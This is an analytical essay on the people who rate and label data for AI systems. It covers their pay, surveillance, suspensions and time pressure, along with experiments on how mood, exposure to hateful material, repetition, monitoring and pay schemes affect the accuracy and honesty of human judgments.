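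Raters can also be wrong without realizing that they lack expertise. An evaluator in Arkansas told the union that a model had given "completely false" advice by recommending ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. But a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology concluded that ginkgo extract probably improves the condition. The model may still have overstated the case for ginkgo, and the evaluator didn't say how they rated the answer. However, a conscientious rater who marked it down as baseless would have been mistaken.

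Vendors don't always use the expertise they recruit. A worker with a PhD said that a vendor sought biology specialists but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. Another worker at GlobalLogic had become skilled at judging factual accuracy and tone, and enjoyed it, but managers changed her tasks without warning. Her work now changes each day, and little of it uses what she learned.

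Poor instructions may account for many bad labels. An AI fact checker in Florida, who had seen three or four revisions in quick succession, guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) similarly argues that requesters, the people who commission data work, undermine data quality through their practices, and calls for changes to how they design and manage tasks.

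### Hidden hours and forbidden chatbots

Mercor's professionals earn more than most of these raters but describe some of the same pressures. Many work while a program called Insightful records their activity, and Mercor's help page has instructions for contractors if it fails to sync. According to 凤凰网's translation of the Verge feature, the company could deduct time the software classed as unproductive, and a message appeared if contractors hadn't typed for several minutes. Some have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle", according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*.

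Almost every worker interviewed for the feature said that projects became more demanding over time, with less time per task and lower pay. One contractor, a television writer given the name Chris, noticed that colleagues who mentioned in the group chat that they had run over the limit on a difficult task were gone from the project by the next day. He began switching off Insightful while he read instructions, and if he reached the limit, he turned off the timer and finished the task unpaid.

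Chris was clearly worse off, but his work may not have suffered, because he still took the time he needed. The time records, however, understated how long the tasks really took. A manager could use them to justify an even shorter limit, and they would mislead a researcher looking for signs of fatigue in how long people spend on each item.

A retail expert on another project did change the data. Her job was to write requests that would make a model fail, such as a request to build an inventory dashboard. Managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to five, then three and a half. She switched off Insightful, gave her draft to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, had it rewritten to sound more human.

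Her account is more credible than a general complaint about quality because she was admitting to something every data company forbids. A laboratory that bought her work was paying for a professional's knowledge of where models fail in retail, but it got requests shaped partly by chatbots' suggestions. She blamed the shorter limit. Pressure made the shortcut more tempting, but nothing she described depended on her being distressed.

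Long and unpredictable hours are more likely to affect work through fatigue. One team spent several days working 16 hours a day on documents for a simulated company. In the passage quoted by Almost Social, one worker asked how long the tasks would last, and another wanted to know whether there would be time to sleep. Nobody answered, and colleagues exchanged advice on staying awake. Their work was probably less careful by the end of the night, but none of them described a particular mistake.

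### Scores, suspensions and the expected answer

Content moderators in Kenya describe jobs in which software scores nearly everything they do. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), workers said that measures including tasks completed per hour, accuracy, decision speed, idle time and attendance affected their shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. Their employers could also put them "on the bench", an unpaid suspension during which they had to remain available. A former moderator called Lilian spent months at a time on the bench and struggled to pay for rent and food, and another, Vivian, never got a call to return.

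Vivian also said that disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could affect a worker's bonus and job security. Workers there apparently had to guess the software's answer. A moderator who thinks the software is wrong then has a financial reason to agree with it, and the company would record that agreement as an improvement in accuracy.

Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge material about the war there while the war was affecting his own people. Much of the material was ambiguous, and hate speech could be hard to tell from news reporting, but the system required an immediate yes-or-no decision. He said this hurt moderators' scores and bonuses. His account describes both distress and difficult judgments, so it is plausible that the work harmed him and that his decisions were worse. However, a lower score shows only that he disagreed with the standard more often,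 and given his knowledge of Tigray, he may have been right in some of those cases.

American raters also face suspensions. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, 88% of them without pay. A former Outlier worker who lost access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines emailed for help and got what looked like an automated reply. A manager eventually restored the account, and the worker concluded that an automated system had flagged it for no good reason. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said the platform doesn't explain suspensions.

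Rejected work often comes without an explanation too, and a rater who doesn't know what she did wrong can't correct it in later labels. In the survey, only 14% of respondents found the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear. The former Outlier worker, a business specialist, recalled that a reviewer without that expertise marked down their answer. Managers advised against spending time on an appeal and suggested raising the average by submitting more good work. That advice leaves a wrong correction in place and encourages the expert to avoid similar disagreements.

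Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* linked this kind of deference to insecurity. They argued that data workers in Latin America obeyed instructions that reflected the client's view of the world because they depended on precarious jobs. This fits the incentives that Vivian and the Outlier worker described, but none of the raters quoted here said they had chosen an answer they thought was worse because a checker would prefer it. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a rater who admitted it would be confessing to dishonest work, and one who had followed a client's preferences for months might no longer notice a conflict with her own.

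Fear can also prevent raters from reporting problems. A contractor training Google's Bard chatbot said that a "culture of fear" was "not conducive" to quality (Alba, 2023, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*). In February 2025, GlobalLogic team leader Levario told reporters that workers who asked for better conditions were "intimidated or fired". Fortune (2025) reported that the company had introduced a new policy on "social spaces" that month, after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. Workers who can't safely discuss their pay may also hesitate to tell a manager that an instruction makes no sense, though neither worker gave an example of a bad label resulting from this.

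High pay doesn't prevent sudden dismissal. Contractors on a Mercor project called Musen, who analyzed video for platforms such as Instagram and Facebook, had expected work until December. In VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, one of them called the end of the project "very sudden", and another objected to the company dumping thousands of people. Dismissed raters no longer contribute data, so any effect on quality would have to come from what people do beforehand, when they suspect their work is about to end.

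### What workers value and what companies answer

Many raters want to keep these jobs. Respondents to the union survey valued remote work and the freedom to take breaks and choose their hours, and 34% reported having a disability. One contractor had returned to online work after catching COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. Others had made friends with colleagues they had never met in person. A Telus worker in Virginia thought the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with some of their concerns.

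Professionals also describe satisfaction, especially at the start. Katya, a journalist turned content marketer, told The Verge that her first Mercor project was interesting, paid well and felt like a real job, according to 凤凰网's translation. The project ended within days. Chris said Mercor was his only current source of income and that he knew award-winning producers and directors who supported their families this way. Advisor Perspectives calls professional AI training the one clear example of new work that AI has created.

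Pride in the work probably improves the labels, but it can make poor conditions harder to accept. A woman who worked on Google's Gemini as a prompt engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that she had wanted to help create more ethical guidelines for the technology. She and about five others who had worked at GlobalLogic found the experience disheartening and felt the company didn't treat them as respected professionals.

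Data companies say they monitor contractors to record hours accurately and to catch those who use AI. Their concern is reasonable, since clients are paying for human expertise and some contractors, including the retail expert, do cheat. But she cheated after the company shortened her deadline, and she avoided the software by switching it off, which weakens the case for monitoring. Mechanical Turk says it withholds the reasons for suspensions because scammers could exploit them. Pawloski responds that other people's fraud doesn't justify taking away honest workers' livelihoods without an explanation.

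### Who tells these stories

The union survey reached 160 people from a global workforce that the survey's publishers estimate at tens of thousands. They tested the questions on union members, then circulated the survey on social media and through workers' networks. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, stated that the results would support organizations "working to build worker power". People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages describe the respondents, not American raters in general. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The report states that 86% worried about their finances, but its breakdown of 63% often and 26% sometimes adds up to 89%.

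Its publishers also have a reason to connect poor conditions with bad AI, because the connection makes the conditions a concern for the public as well as for workers. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released the findings as themes that "should concern policymakers". The report states that workers' lack of control leads to higher-risk AI systems, but the survey contains no measurements of labels or models. It supports the narrower conclusion that many respondents believed their time limits and training were inadequate for accurate work.

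The other accounts have similar limits. Asia's essay belongs to a project that exists to promote data workers' demands, and he interviewed colleagues who shared his experience. AlgorithmWatch found its workers through private messaging groups and gives no sample size or reply from their employers. The Verge's reporter spoke to more than 30 people, most of whom used false names because they feared retaliation. Their fears are understandable given the agreements they had signed, but readers can't check most of these stories.

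Some details are more believable because the accounts agree. Workers at Telus, Outlier, Digitive and Mercor all describe time limits too short for the task, though they had different managers and clients. They also make specific claims, such as a five-minute allowance for a three-hour video, that a vendor could disprove by publishing its records. It is harder to tell how common such experiences are. Contented raters have little reason to contact a union or a journalist, and raters with the most to lose from breaking a non-disclosure agreement have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the missing accounts could be better or worse than the ones on record.

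## Experiments on mood, disturbing material and judgment

Workers' accounts can't show whether a rater in a better state would have given a different label. To find out, researchers have to give the same items to people in different emotional states and compare their answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have done this with crowd workers, students and content moderators. Their studies are about people's work and judgments, not harm to their wellbeing. In some, the researchers only asked participants about their moods, so it's hard to say what caused any difference in the work.

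### Mood and tasks with a right answer

For *Just the Right Mood for HIT!* (2020), Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon recruited 600 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker first picked the mood closest to their own from a picture scale with four pleasant options (cheerful, excited, relaxed and calm), four unpleasant ones (tense, irritated, sad and bored) and a neutral one. Each then did between five and 50 small tasks of a single type: looking up a shop's star rating, judging the sentiment of a review, reading distorted letters or naming an animal in a photograph. A third of the workers used an ordinary web page, and the others got their tasks from a chatbot with either an enthusiastic or a reserved manner.

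According to the paper's summary, workers in a pleasant mood produced results over 20% better, but that was the best case, found only in the chatbot versions of the star-rating task. With the enthusiastic chatbot, workers in pleasant moods got 68.2% of answers right and those in unpleasant moods got 46.3%. With the reserved chatbot, the figures were 63.3% and 43.1%. Qiu and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between moods for the other three tasks, including sentiment, which is the closest of the four to rating.

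The chatbot may have mattered as much as the mood. Workers in unpleasant moods averaged 76.1% on the star-rating task when they used the ordinary web page, better than cheerful workers did with either chatbot. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people in a bad mood may not want to hold a conversation. If so, the result has little bearing on raters who click through a web form.

The samples were also small. Each combination of task and interface had 50 workers, of whom only about 11 would have been in an unpleasant mood. The two significant differences had p-values of about .03. If mood made no difference, a study with eight independent comparisons would still produce two or more significant differences about 6% of the time, and one with twelve would do so about 12% of the time.

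Workers reported their moods before starting, so bad results can't have caused the bad moods. But because nobody assigned the moods, a sleepless night or a noisy home could have caused both. Qiu and colleagues considered it unethical to put workers in a bad mood on purpose, which helps explain why this kind of research relies on self-reports.

Related studies have had conflicting results. Zhuang and Gadiraju (2019) used the same picture scale with crowd workers who were looking up information, and found that mood was linked to how engaged the workers felt but not to how well they performed. Another study from the same year, which Qiu and colleagues cite, found that workers in pleasant moods did significantly better at finding information. These findings are weak evidence that a bad mood makes crowd workers less accurate. They provide no evidence about how mood affects preferences, because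 every task had an answer key.

### Assigned moods and creative work

Some researchers have changed people's moods instead of asking about them. In affective priming, they show participants something meant to lift or lower their mood before or during a task. In *Affective Computational Priming and Creativity*, Lewis, Dontcheva and Gerber embedded this material in the software participants were using.

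*Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Morris, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2013) describes three experiments in which crowd workers did creative tasks. Workers primed to feel happy did better than others, but workers who merely reported feeling happy did worse. People who say they are happy may differ from others in many ways, such as how critical they are of their own ideas. A company that relied on self-reports might conclude that it should hire less happy people, when improving its existing workers' moods would have helped more.

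The way people are paid can change how mood affects their work. In *Cheer Up*, an experiment in which people made up puzzles, a good mood increased creativity at first, but the benefit faded when pay depended on performance. People in a negative mood who were paid by quantity produced the most puzzles, but their puzzles were the least creative. Many raters work under similar terms, with a fee per task and a time limit.

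These findings apply best to raters who write something, such as an ideal answer, a rubric or a prompt meant to make a model fail. A priming effect on creativity may not extend to choosing between two finished answers, which requires much less invention.

### Hateful material and judgments of offense

Desensitization is a weakening of the emotional response to something after repeated exposure. A desensitized safety labeler would find the five-hundredth threat milder than the first, even if the two were equally bad.

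*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports the most relevant experiment, which involved 76 people. According to International Business Times, they were Polish undergraduates who thought they were judging the design and readability of five pages from discussion forums. Those who had been through this "desensitization training" were afterwards less sensitive to hate speech, and more prejudiced against its targets, than a control group. ISRA's *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice* describes this prejudice as being less willing to accept members of minorities in their close environment.

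Participants didn't choose what they read, so the experiment is better evidence of cause than a survey. But if the groups were equal in size, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, and significant results from samples this small often overstate the true effect. Soral and colleagues also surveyed 1,007 adults and 682 adolescents and found that those who saw hate speech more often were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced. These findings fit the experiment, although prejudiced people may also spend more time on sites where hate speech is common.

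A brain-imaging study points in the same direction but found no clear change in what participants reported. Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, randomly assigned 30 Polish adults to read either hateful comments about Arab and Muslim migrants or comments about other public issues, for about 14 minutes in total. Both sets were negative in tone, so they differed mainly in whether they attacked a minority. Between batches of comments, participants read short stories about Polish and Arab men, some of whom were in pain, and rated their empathy from 1 to 4.

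After hateful comments, stories about pain produced less activity than other stories in a brain region involved in understanding other people's minds, whether the man in pain was Polish or Arab. The empathy ratings, which are all a developer would see, averaged 3.23 after hateful comments and 3.55 after other comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with 15 people in each group, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than one standard deviation, so it doesn't show that the ratings were unaffected.

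Both experiments were small for this field. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review of 55 studies, lists experiments with 69 to 1,112 participants.

Exposure can also make people less tolerant of offensive speech. In one experiment in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, some of the roughly 1,900 respondents saw examples of hate speech before giving their views on free expression. They were about eight percentage points less likely than the others to agree that people should be able to express deeply offensive opinions in public. A few examples may remind people why hate speech is harmful, and long exposure may weaken that reaction. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that explanation, and none studied professional moderators.

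### Experience of abuse and toxicity labels

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) is closer to rating, because its participants labeled online comments as toxic or not. Participants who said they had witnessed toxic content online had 22% lower odds of calling a comment toxic, while those who said they had been its target had 48% higher odds. Considering each experience separately, about 44% of witnesses and 60% of targets would call a comment toxic if it would otherwise split people evenly.

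Participants labeled the comments before answering the questions about their experience. People who see toxicity easily would probably label more comments as toxic and also remember more abuse. That could explain the targets' higher ratings, but it would have raised the witnesses' ratings too, and theirs were lower. This makes the result for witnesses somewhat more convincing, though it is still only a correlation.

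The paper suggests that witnesses may give lower ratings because they compare each new comment with worse ones they have seen, not necessarily because they have become numb. If so, their idea of what counts as "toxic" has changed, but their feelings may be intact. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found a short-term version of this problem in three datasets, where the label for one item depended partly on the item before it. A low-quality item could raise or lower the next score.

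If people rate insults as milder after reading violent threats, they may be comparing the insults with the threats, or they may have become desensitized. To tell which, an experimenter needs to measure how long the change lasts. The effect of a simple comparison should disappear after a few ordinary comments, while desensitization should persist. The cause also matters to an employer, because scored examples of each level of harm might correct a shifted standard within minutes but wouldn't restore a lost emotional reaction.

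### Repetition and belief

Content moderators have also taken part in experiments on the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 199 moderators, mostly from India and the Philippines, during their workday at the outsourcing company TaskUs. The moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of which were false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The 7.1%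 increase reported in the paper is relative.

Repetition increased belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. It would make a moderator slightly more accurate on true claims and slightly less accurate on false ones, so it would reduce accuracy most in a queue full of false claims. One repetition in a single session is also much milder exposure than months of moderating. Lin and colleagues cite research in which the effect grew with further repetitions, and press reports of former moderators who came to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust. They didn't test what moderators believed about material they had seen on the job.

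In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some participants rated the accuracy of the headlines on first reading instead of how interesting they were. Repetition then no longer made false headlines more believable to them. Lin and colleagues got the same result in samples of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Several of the researchers worked for TaskUs, which has an interest in cheap ways to prevent the effect, but they had registered their plans for all the experiments in advance.

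The wider evidence for the illusory truth effect is strong. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. Earlier studies found that the effect persisted even when people had relevant knowledge or were rewarded for accuracy.

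For raters, the risk depends on whether the instructions ask them to check facts. Someone who compares the tone of chatbot answers all day may read the same false claim about a vaccine in dozens of them without having to ask whether it is true. If she later moves to a fact-checking project, the claim may look familiar and therefore plausible. Someone who checked the claim the first time should be better protected. A whole team could pick up the same false belief this way. A contented rater would be just as exposed to this effect as a distressed one.

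### Feelings as information

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters favor comforting answers, partly because of the feelings-as-information theory in psychology. When people judge something, they often consider how they feel while thinking about it. This usually works, because the thing they are judging caused the feeling. But people can't always separate that reaction from a mood they already had, so a bad morning can make an unrelated essay seem worse.

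The best-known evidence comes from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. They telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. This fits the theory well, since people who notice why they feel low should stop treating the feeling as evidence about their lives.

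Later research has not supported an effect of that size. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no consistent link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues reported nine new tests of whether mood changes people's judgments of their life satisfaction, and found much weaker effects than the original paper had. These results don't refute the theory as a whole. People know a great deal about their own lives, so mood may influence those judgments less than it influences a quick judgment about two unfamiliar texts. But the 1983 result is not enough reason to assume a large effect on raters.

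Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has lost her job and is afraid to tell her parents. One reply warmly acknowledges how frightening this must be and invites her to say more. The other briskly gives the deadline for claiming unemployment benefits and suggests a way to start the conversation with her parents. Both are acceptable, so there is no single correct choice.

A rater in a neutral mood might give a warm reply 5 out of 7 and a brisk one 4. After a bad morning, she might mistake her low mood for a reaction to the replies and score each one a point lower. She would still prefer the warm reply, so her preference label would be the same. A mood that lowers every score equally biases ratings of single answers but doesn't affect comparisons between them.

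Her preference changes only if her mood affects her score for one reply more than the other. She might blame her unease on the warm reply, because it dwells on the user's fear, and lower its score to 3 while leaving the brisk one at 4. Or she might find the brisk reply cold and prefer the warm one more strongly than before. The theory alone doesn't determine which will happen. To predict a shift towards warmth, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk must also assume that distressed people seek comfort, even in replies written for someone else.

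An easy way to test the theory is to ask raters how their shift has gone just before they compare the replies. The question should bring their choices closer to those of unstrained raters if they are misreading their own moods, but make little difference if they have become desensitized.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different levels of strain and then compared their preference labels for AI outputs. Munir and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot that drew out annotators' own experiences came close, but it measured harm ratings and did not put anyone under strain.

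*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker et al., 2025) used mouse tracking to record which parts of a prompt and two responses people read before choosing the response they preferred. Annotators reread a response in about half of all trials, usually the one they then chose, and rarely went back to the prompt. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, and long reading times with lower agreement, perhaps because hard comparisons take longer. The study didn't measure mood or strain, but an experiment that did could use the same method to show whether strained raters read less, or read just as carefully but choose differently.

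The missing experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose unstrained raters split evenly between the warm and brisk replies, and strain raises the share choosing the warm one to 65%, the same size of shift as in the earlier example of rater state bias. With one label per rater, about 170 raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a shift to 55% would require about 1,600 in each group, or fewer if each rater judged many pairs.

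Qiu and colleagues' ethical objection applies to experiments that add distress, but a company whose staff already label disturbing material could run one without adding any. It could randomly assign some of them to spend a morning on that work and the rest to spend it on a neutral task, then have everyone compare the same pairs of replies in the afternoon. Nobody would see more disturbing material than usual, and both groups would have worked the same number of hours. However, one morning can't reproduce months of exposure. To study longer exposure, the company could randomize the order in which staff permanently stop labeling disturbing material, and compare the preferences of those who have stopped with those of colleagues still waiting to stop.

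## Experiments on monitoring, pay and honest work

How an employer monitors and pays a rater may affect whether she reports her honest judgment. For decades, researchers have studied how monitoring and pay affect honest work, often in call centers and laboratories. None of the experiments described here involved people who rate AI outputs. The findings on stress are about harm to workers, while those on mistakes and cheating are about the quality of their work, usually on tasks where the right answer could be checked later.

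### What electronic monitoring does on average

In electronic monitoring, software records and scores work, for example by tracking typing speed or idle time. Companies mostly justify it as a way to maintain performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) tested that claim by pooling 233 results from 70 samples. It also examined counterproductive behavior, meaning deliberate violations of an organization's norms, such as loafing or wasting its resources.

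| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | .11 | .05 to .17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −.10 | −.16 to −.04 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −.01 | −.06 to .03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 11 | 2,815 | .09 | .02 to .16 |

These correlations are small. Suppose a company monitors half of its workforce and stress scores follow a bell curve. A correlation of .11 would mean that the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored colleagues, compared with 50% if there were no difference. On average, monitoring did not affect the amount or quality of work, though the estimate for quality was imprecise (−.12 to .10).

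The average correlation can be near zero even when monitoring has real effects in both directions. For counterproductive behavior, Siegel and colleagues estimated that the variation in the true correlation between studies was larger than the average correlation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less misconduct in roughly three out of ten settings.

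An early version of another meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found a stronger link with stress. Across 73 samples and 17,512 people, the correlation between monitoring and stress was .19, and it was similar whatever purpose the employer stated. Monitoring also had a small positive correlation with task performance (.11). The expanded version, published later with 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and again found that it increases stress.

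In the early version, task performance correlated .20 with monitoring for administrative or safety reasons, such as cameras worn by police officers, and −.05 with monitoring for which the employer gave no reason. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

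Many raters work under targets and get regular scores, and both seem to make monitoring more unpleasant. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of .27 between monitoring and stress in studies where the monitoring system gave workers feedback, and −.02 in studies where it didn't. The correlation with job satisfaction was −.25 where workers had a performance target and −.08 where they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the workplaces could explain the results. For example, monitoring was linked to stress in field studies (.16) but not in laboratory studies (.00), perhaps because a student putting pegs in a box for five minutes has little to lose from a bad score.

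The link between monitoring and misconduct is harder to interpret. Workers reported their own misconduct or their colleagues', and almost all the studies took place outside the laboratory. Companies where workers already loaf are more likely to install monitoring software, which would produce the same correlation even if the software didn't change anyone's behavior.

### Monitoring and the sense of responsibility

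Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) tried to separate cause from effect in two studies, reported in *Stripped of agency* and summarized in Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire*. The first surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were much more likely to ignore instructions, take unscheduled breaks, work slowly on purpose, steal office supplies and damage property. Like the earlier surveys, this one can't show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first.

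They then ran an experiment in which another 200 US employees completed a series of tasks. The researchers told half of the participants to expect digital surveillance. When participants later had an opportunity to cheat, those who expected surveillance cheated more. Existing misconduct can't explain this result, because the researchers decided who would expect surveillance.

Thiel and colleagues attribute the cheating to a weaker sense of responsibility. In both studies, monitored people were more likely to hold whoever was in charge of the surveillance responsible for any misconduct. Fortune (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that monitored employees come to "subconsciously feel that they are less responsible for their own conduct". This is plausible, but people who have cheated also have a reason to blame whoever was in charge, so their answers don't prove that they felt less responsible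 before they cheated.

Fair treatment reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants got the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored people who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. Some US workers describe having completed tasks rejected and losing the payment without an explanation, which puts them in much the same position as participants who never got the promised reward. If the finding applies to raters, an unexplained rejection could make their later labels less honest, even if it was meant to protect quality.

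The size of the effect is uncertain. An experiment with about 100 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 30% to 49%, but would usually miss a rise from 30% to 35%. As with other small experiments, the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. The participants also had little at stake beyond a small reward, unlike a rater whose income depends on one platform.

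### When checks deter cheating

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a US telemarketing company, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. The company's employees asked for donations to a nonprofit by phone and earned bonuses for exceeding targets, which tempted some to invent pledges. Managers therefore called back a fraction of the donors and deducted unconfirmed pledges, known as "bad calls", when calculating bonuses. The magazine gives the number of employees as 768, but the researchers' working paper does not support that figure.

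Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor studied what happened when the company reported fewer bad calls to employees than managers had found, which made checking seem weaker than it was. Cheating increased, but a substantial number of callers cheated no more than before. The researchers also surveyed callers about their attitudes toward their employer and got 156 responses. Callers whose attitudes were below the median had 79% more bad calls. Resentment may have led them to cheat, or they may have come to resent a company that kept deducting from their bonuses.

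This result doesn't necessarily contradict Thiel and colleagues, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Thiel and colleagues compared people who expected surveillance with people who didn't. The telemarketing callers all knew that managers checked pledges, and only the apparent strength of the checks changed. Monitoring could weaken people's own reasons for being honest while giving them a new one, the fear of getting caught.

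A variation on the earlier payoff example shows how both results could be true. Suppose a rater could save time worth $1.20 by guessing instead of checking a fact, and would pay $1.50 to avoid the guilt of doing so. Without monitoring, she checks the fact. Now suppose that monitoring halves the guilt, to $0.75, and that she would lose $5 if caught:

no monitoring: $1.50

5% chance of being caught: $0.75 + 0.05 × $5 = $1.00

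25% chance of being caught: $0.75 + 0.25 × $5 = $2.00

Guessing is worth $1.20 to her, so she guesses only under the weak checks. With strong checks she is honest again, but mainly because she fears being caught, so she would have little reason to take care over work she knew the employer couldn't check. These amounts are invented, and nobody has measured them for raters.

Field evidence from call centers also supports frequent checks. *The Invisible Eye?* reports that employees who were assessed at shorter intervals did better on measures of call quality. Siegel and colleagues' average doesn't rule out such cases. But the employer's own system defined quality, so employees may have learned what it rewarded without serving callers any better. In the telemarketing experiment, pledges could be checked with the donors, who were independent of the company, but a rater's work can usually be checked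 only against another person's opinion.

### Mistakes, lateness and difficult tasks

Monitoring can also affect parts of a job that nobody checks. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) hired 91 students to identify the value and country of origin of 780 euro coins. The work resembles simple labeling because it is repetitive and each coin has a correct answer. The students took four boxes of coins home and returned them the next day at a time they had chosen.

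One group got €20 without any check. The other two groups knew that the researchers would check one of the four boxes, chosen at random. Students in the mild-penalty group lost €1 if they made more than ten mistakes in that box, while those in the harsh-penalty group lost €15 if they made more than two.

| | No check | Mild penalty | Harsh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
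| Students with at most two mistakes | 37% | 40% | 35% |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Belot and Schröder conclude that monitoring improves quality only if the penalty is large. They report 40% fewer mistakes under the harsh penalty, although the averages show a reduction of about a third. This reduction could easily be due to chance. Their statistical method, Poisson regression, assumes that if students average ten mistakes, the standard deviation will be about three, but in the unchecked group it was 16, because a few students were very careless. A simple comparison of the two averages, which allows for this variation, gives a p-value of about .35. The harsh penalty also didn't increase the share of students who made at most two mistakes.

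The evidence on lateness is stronger. Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return late than unmonitored students, after adjustment for gender. Belot and Schröder interpret this as retaliation for distrust, since the size of the penalty made little difference. They found no sign that students were late because they had worked more carefully. Another possibility is that monitored students resented having to come back another day for the rest of their money.

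A rater has many easy ways to retaliate. If the employer scores only her choice between two answers, she could write a careless explanation or decide not to report a confusing instruction without lowering her score. A developer who uses the explanations to write guidelines would then have worse information to work from.

In *Adverse effects of control?*, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) also found that performance fell when they introduced a control mechanism into an existing working relationship on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Performance fell mainly on difficult tasks and didn't change on simple ones. The decline came mostly from workers who had been motivated by something other than money.

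This experiment is some of the most relevant evidence for AI feedback, because Mechanical Turk workers do similar online work and the best-paid rating is difficult. A lawyer who writes a rubric can satisfy activity-tracking software without thinking hard about what makes a contract clause dangerous. Control might therefore do little harm to someone drawing boxes around motorcycles, and more to an expert hired for her interest in the subject. The experiment measured performance, not honesty, so the workers may have put in less effort without breaking any rule.

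### Competitive pay and higher base pay

How employers pay people can also tempt them to cheat. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, hired 81 people in Chicago to phone potential donors for a charity for a single two-and-a-half-hour shift. The call lists repeated a pattern of two "cold" numbers from telephone directories and one "warm" number for someone who had donated in the past three years. Callers had to phone everyone in order, because the charity wanted new donors as well as money.

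Callers who followed that instruction could expect fewer pledges. Calls to warm numbers produced a pledge 7.1% of the time, and calls to cold numbers 0.6%. A caller who kept to the order could expect about 2.8 pledges from 100 calls, while one who phoned only warm numbers could expect 7.1. Callers recorded the result of each call on paper and had no particular reason to think that anyone would compare their records with the phone's.

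Flory and colleagues randomly assigned callers to different pay schemes:

- a flat $12 an hour,
- $8 an hour, plus another $8 for whichever of two callers raised more in pledges,
- $16 an hour, with the same $8 prize.

The flat and low-base schemes cost the employer the same on average, so differences between them reflect competition and not the amount of pay. Competition increased productivity but also led callers to skip more cold numbers. Some recorded false results for calls they hadn't made, and some left the numbers for colleagues on the next shift. A manager who counted only pledges would have missed this cheating, which may explain part of the extra productivity, since skipping cold numbers leaves more time for warm ones.

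Most callers did not cheat in every way they could. Almost none removed warm numbers from the list to hurt the next shift, and Flory and colleagues found no evidence that callers overstated the pledges they had raised.

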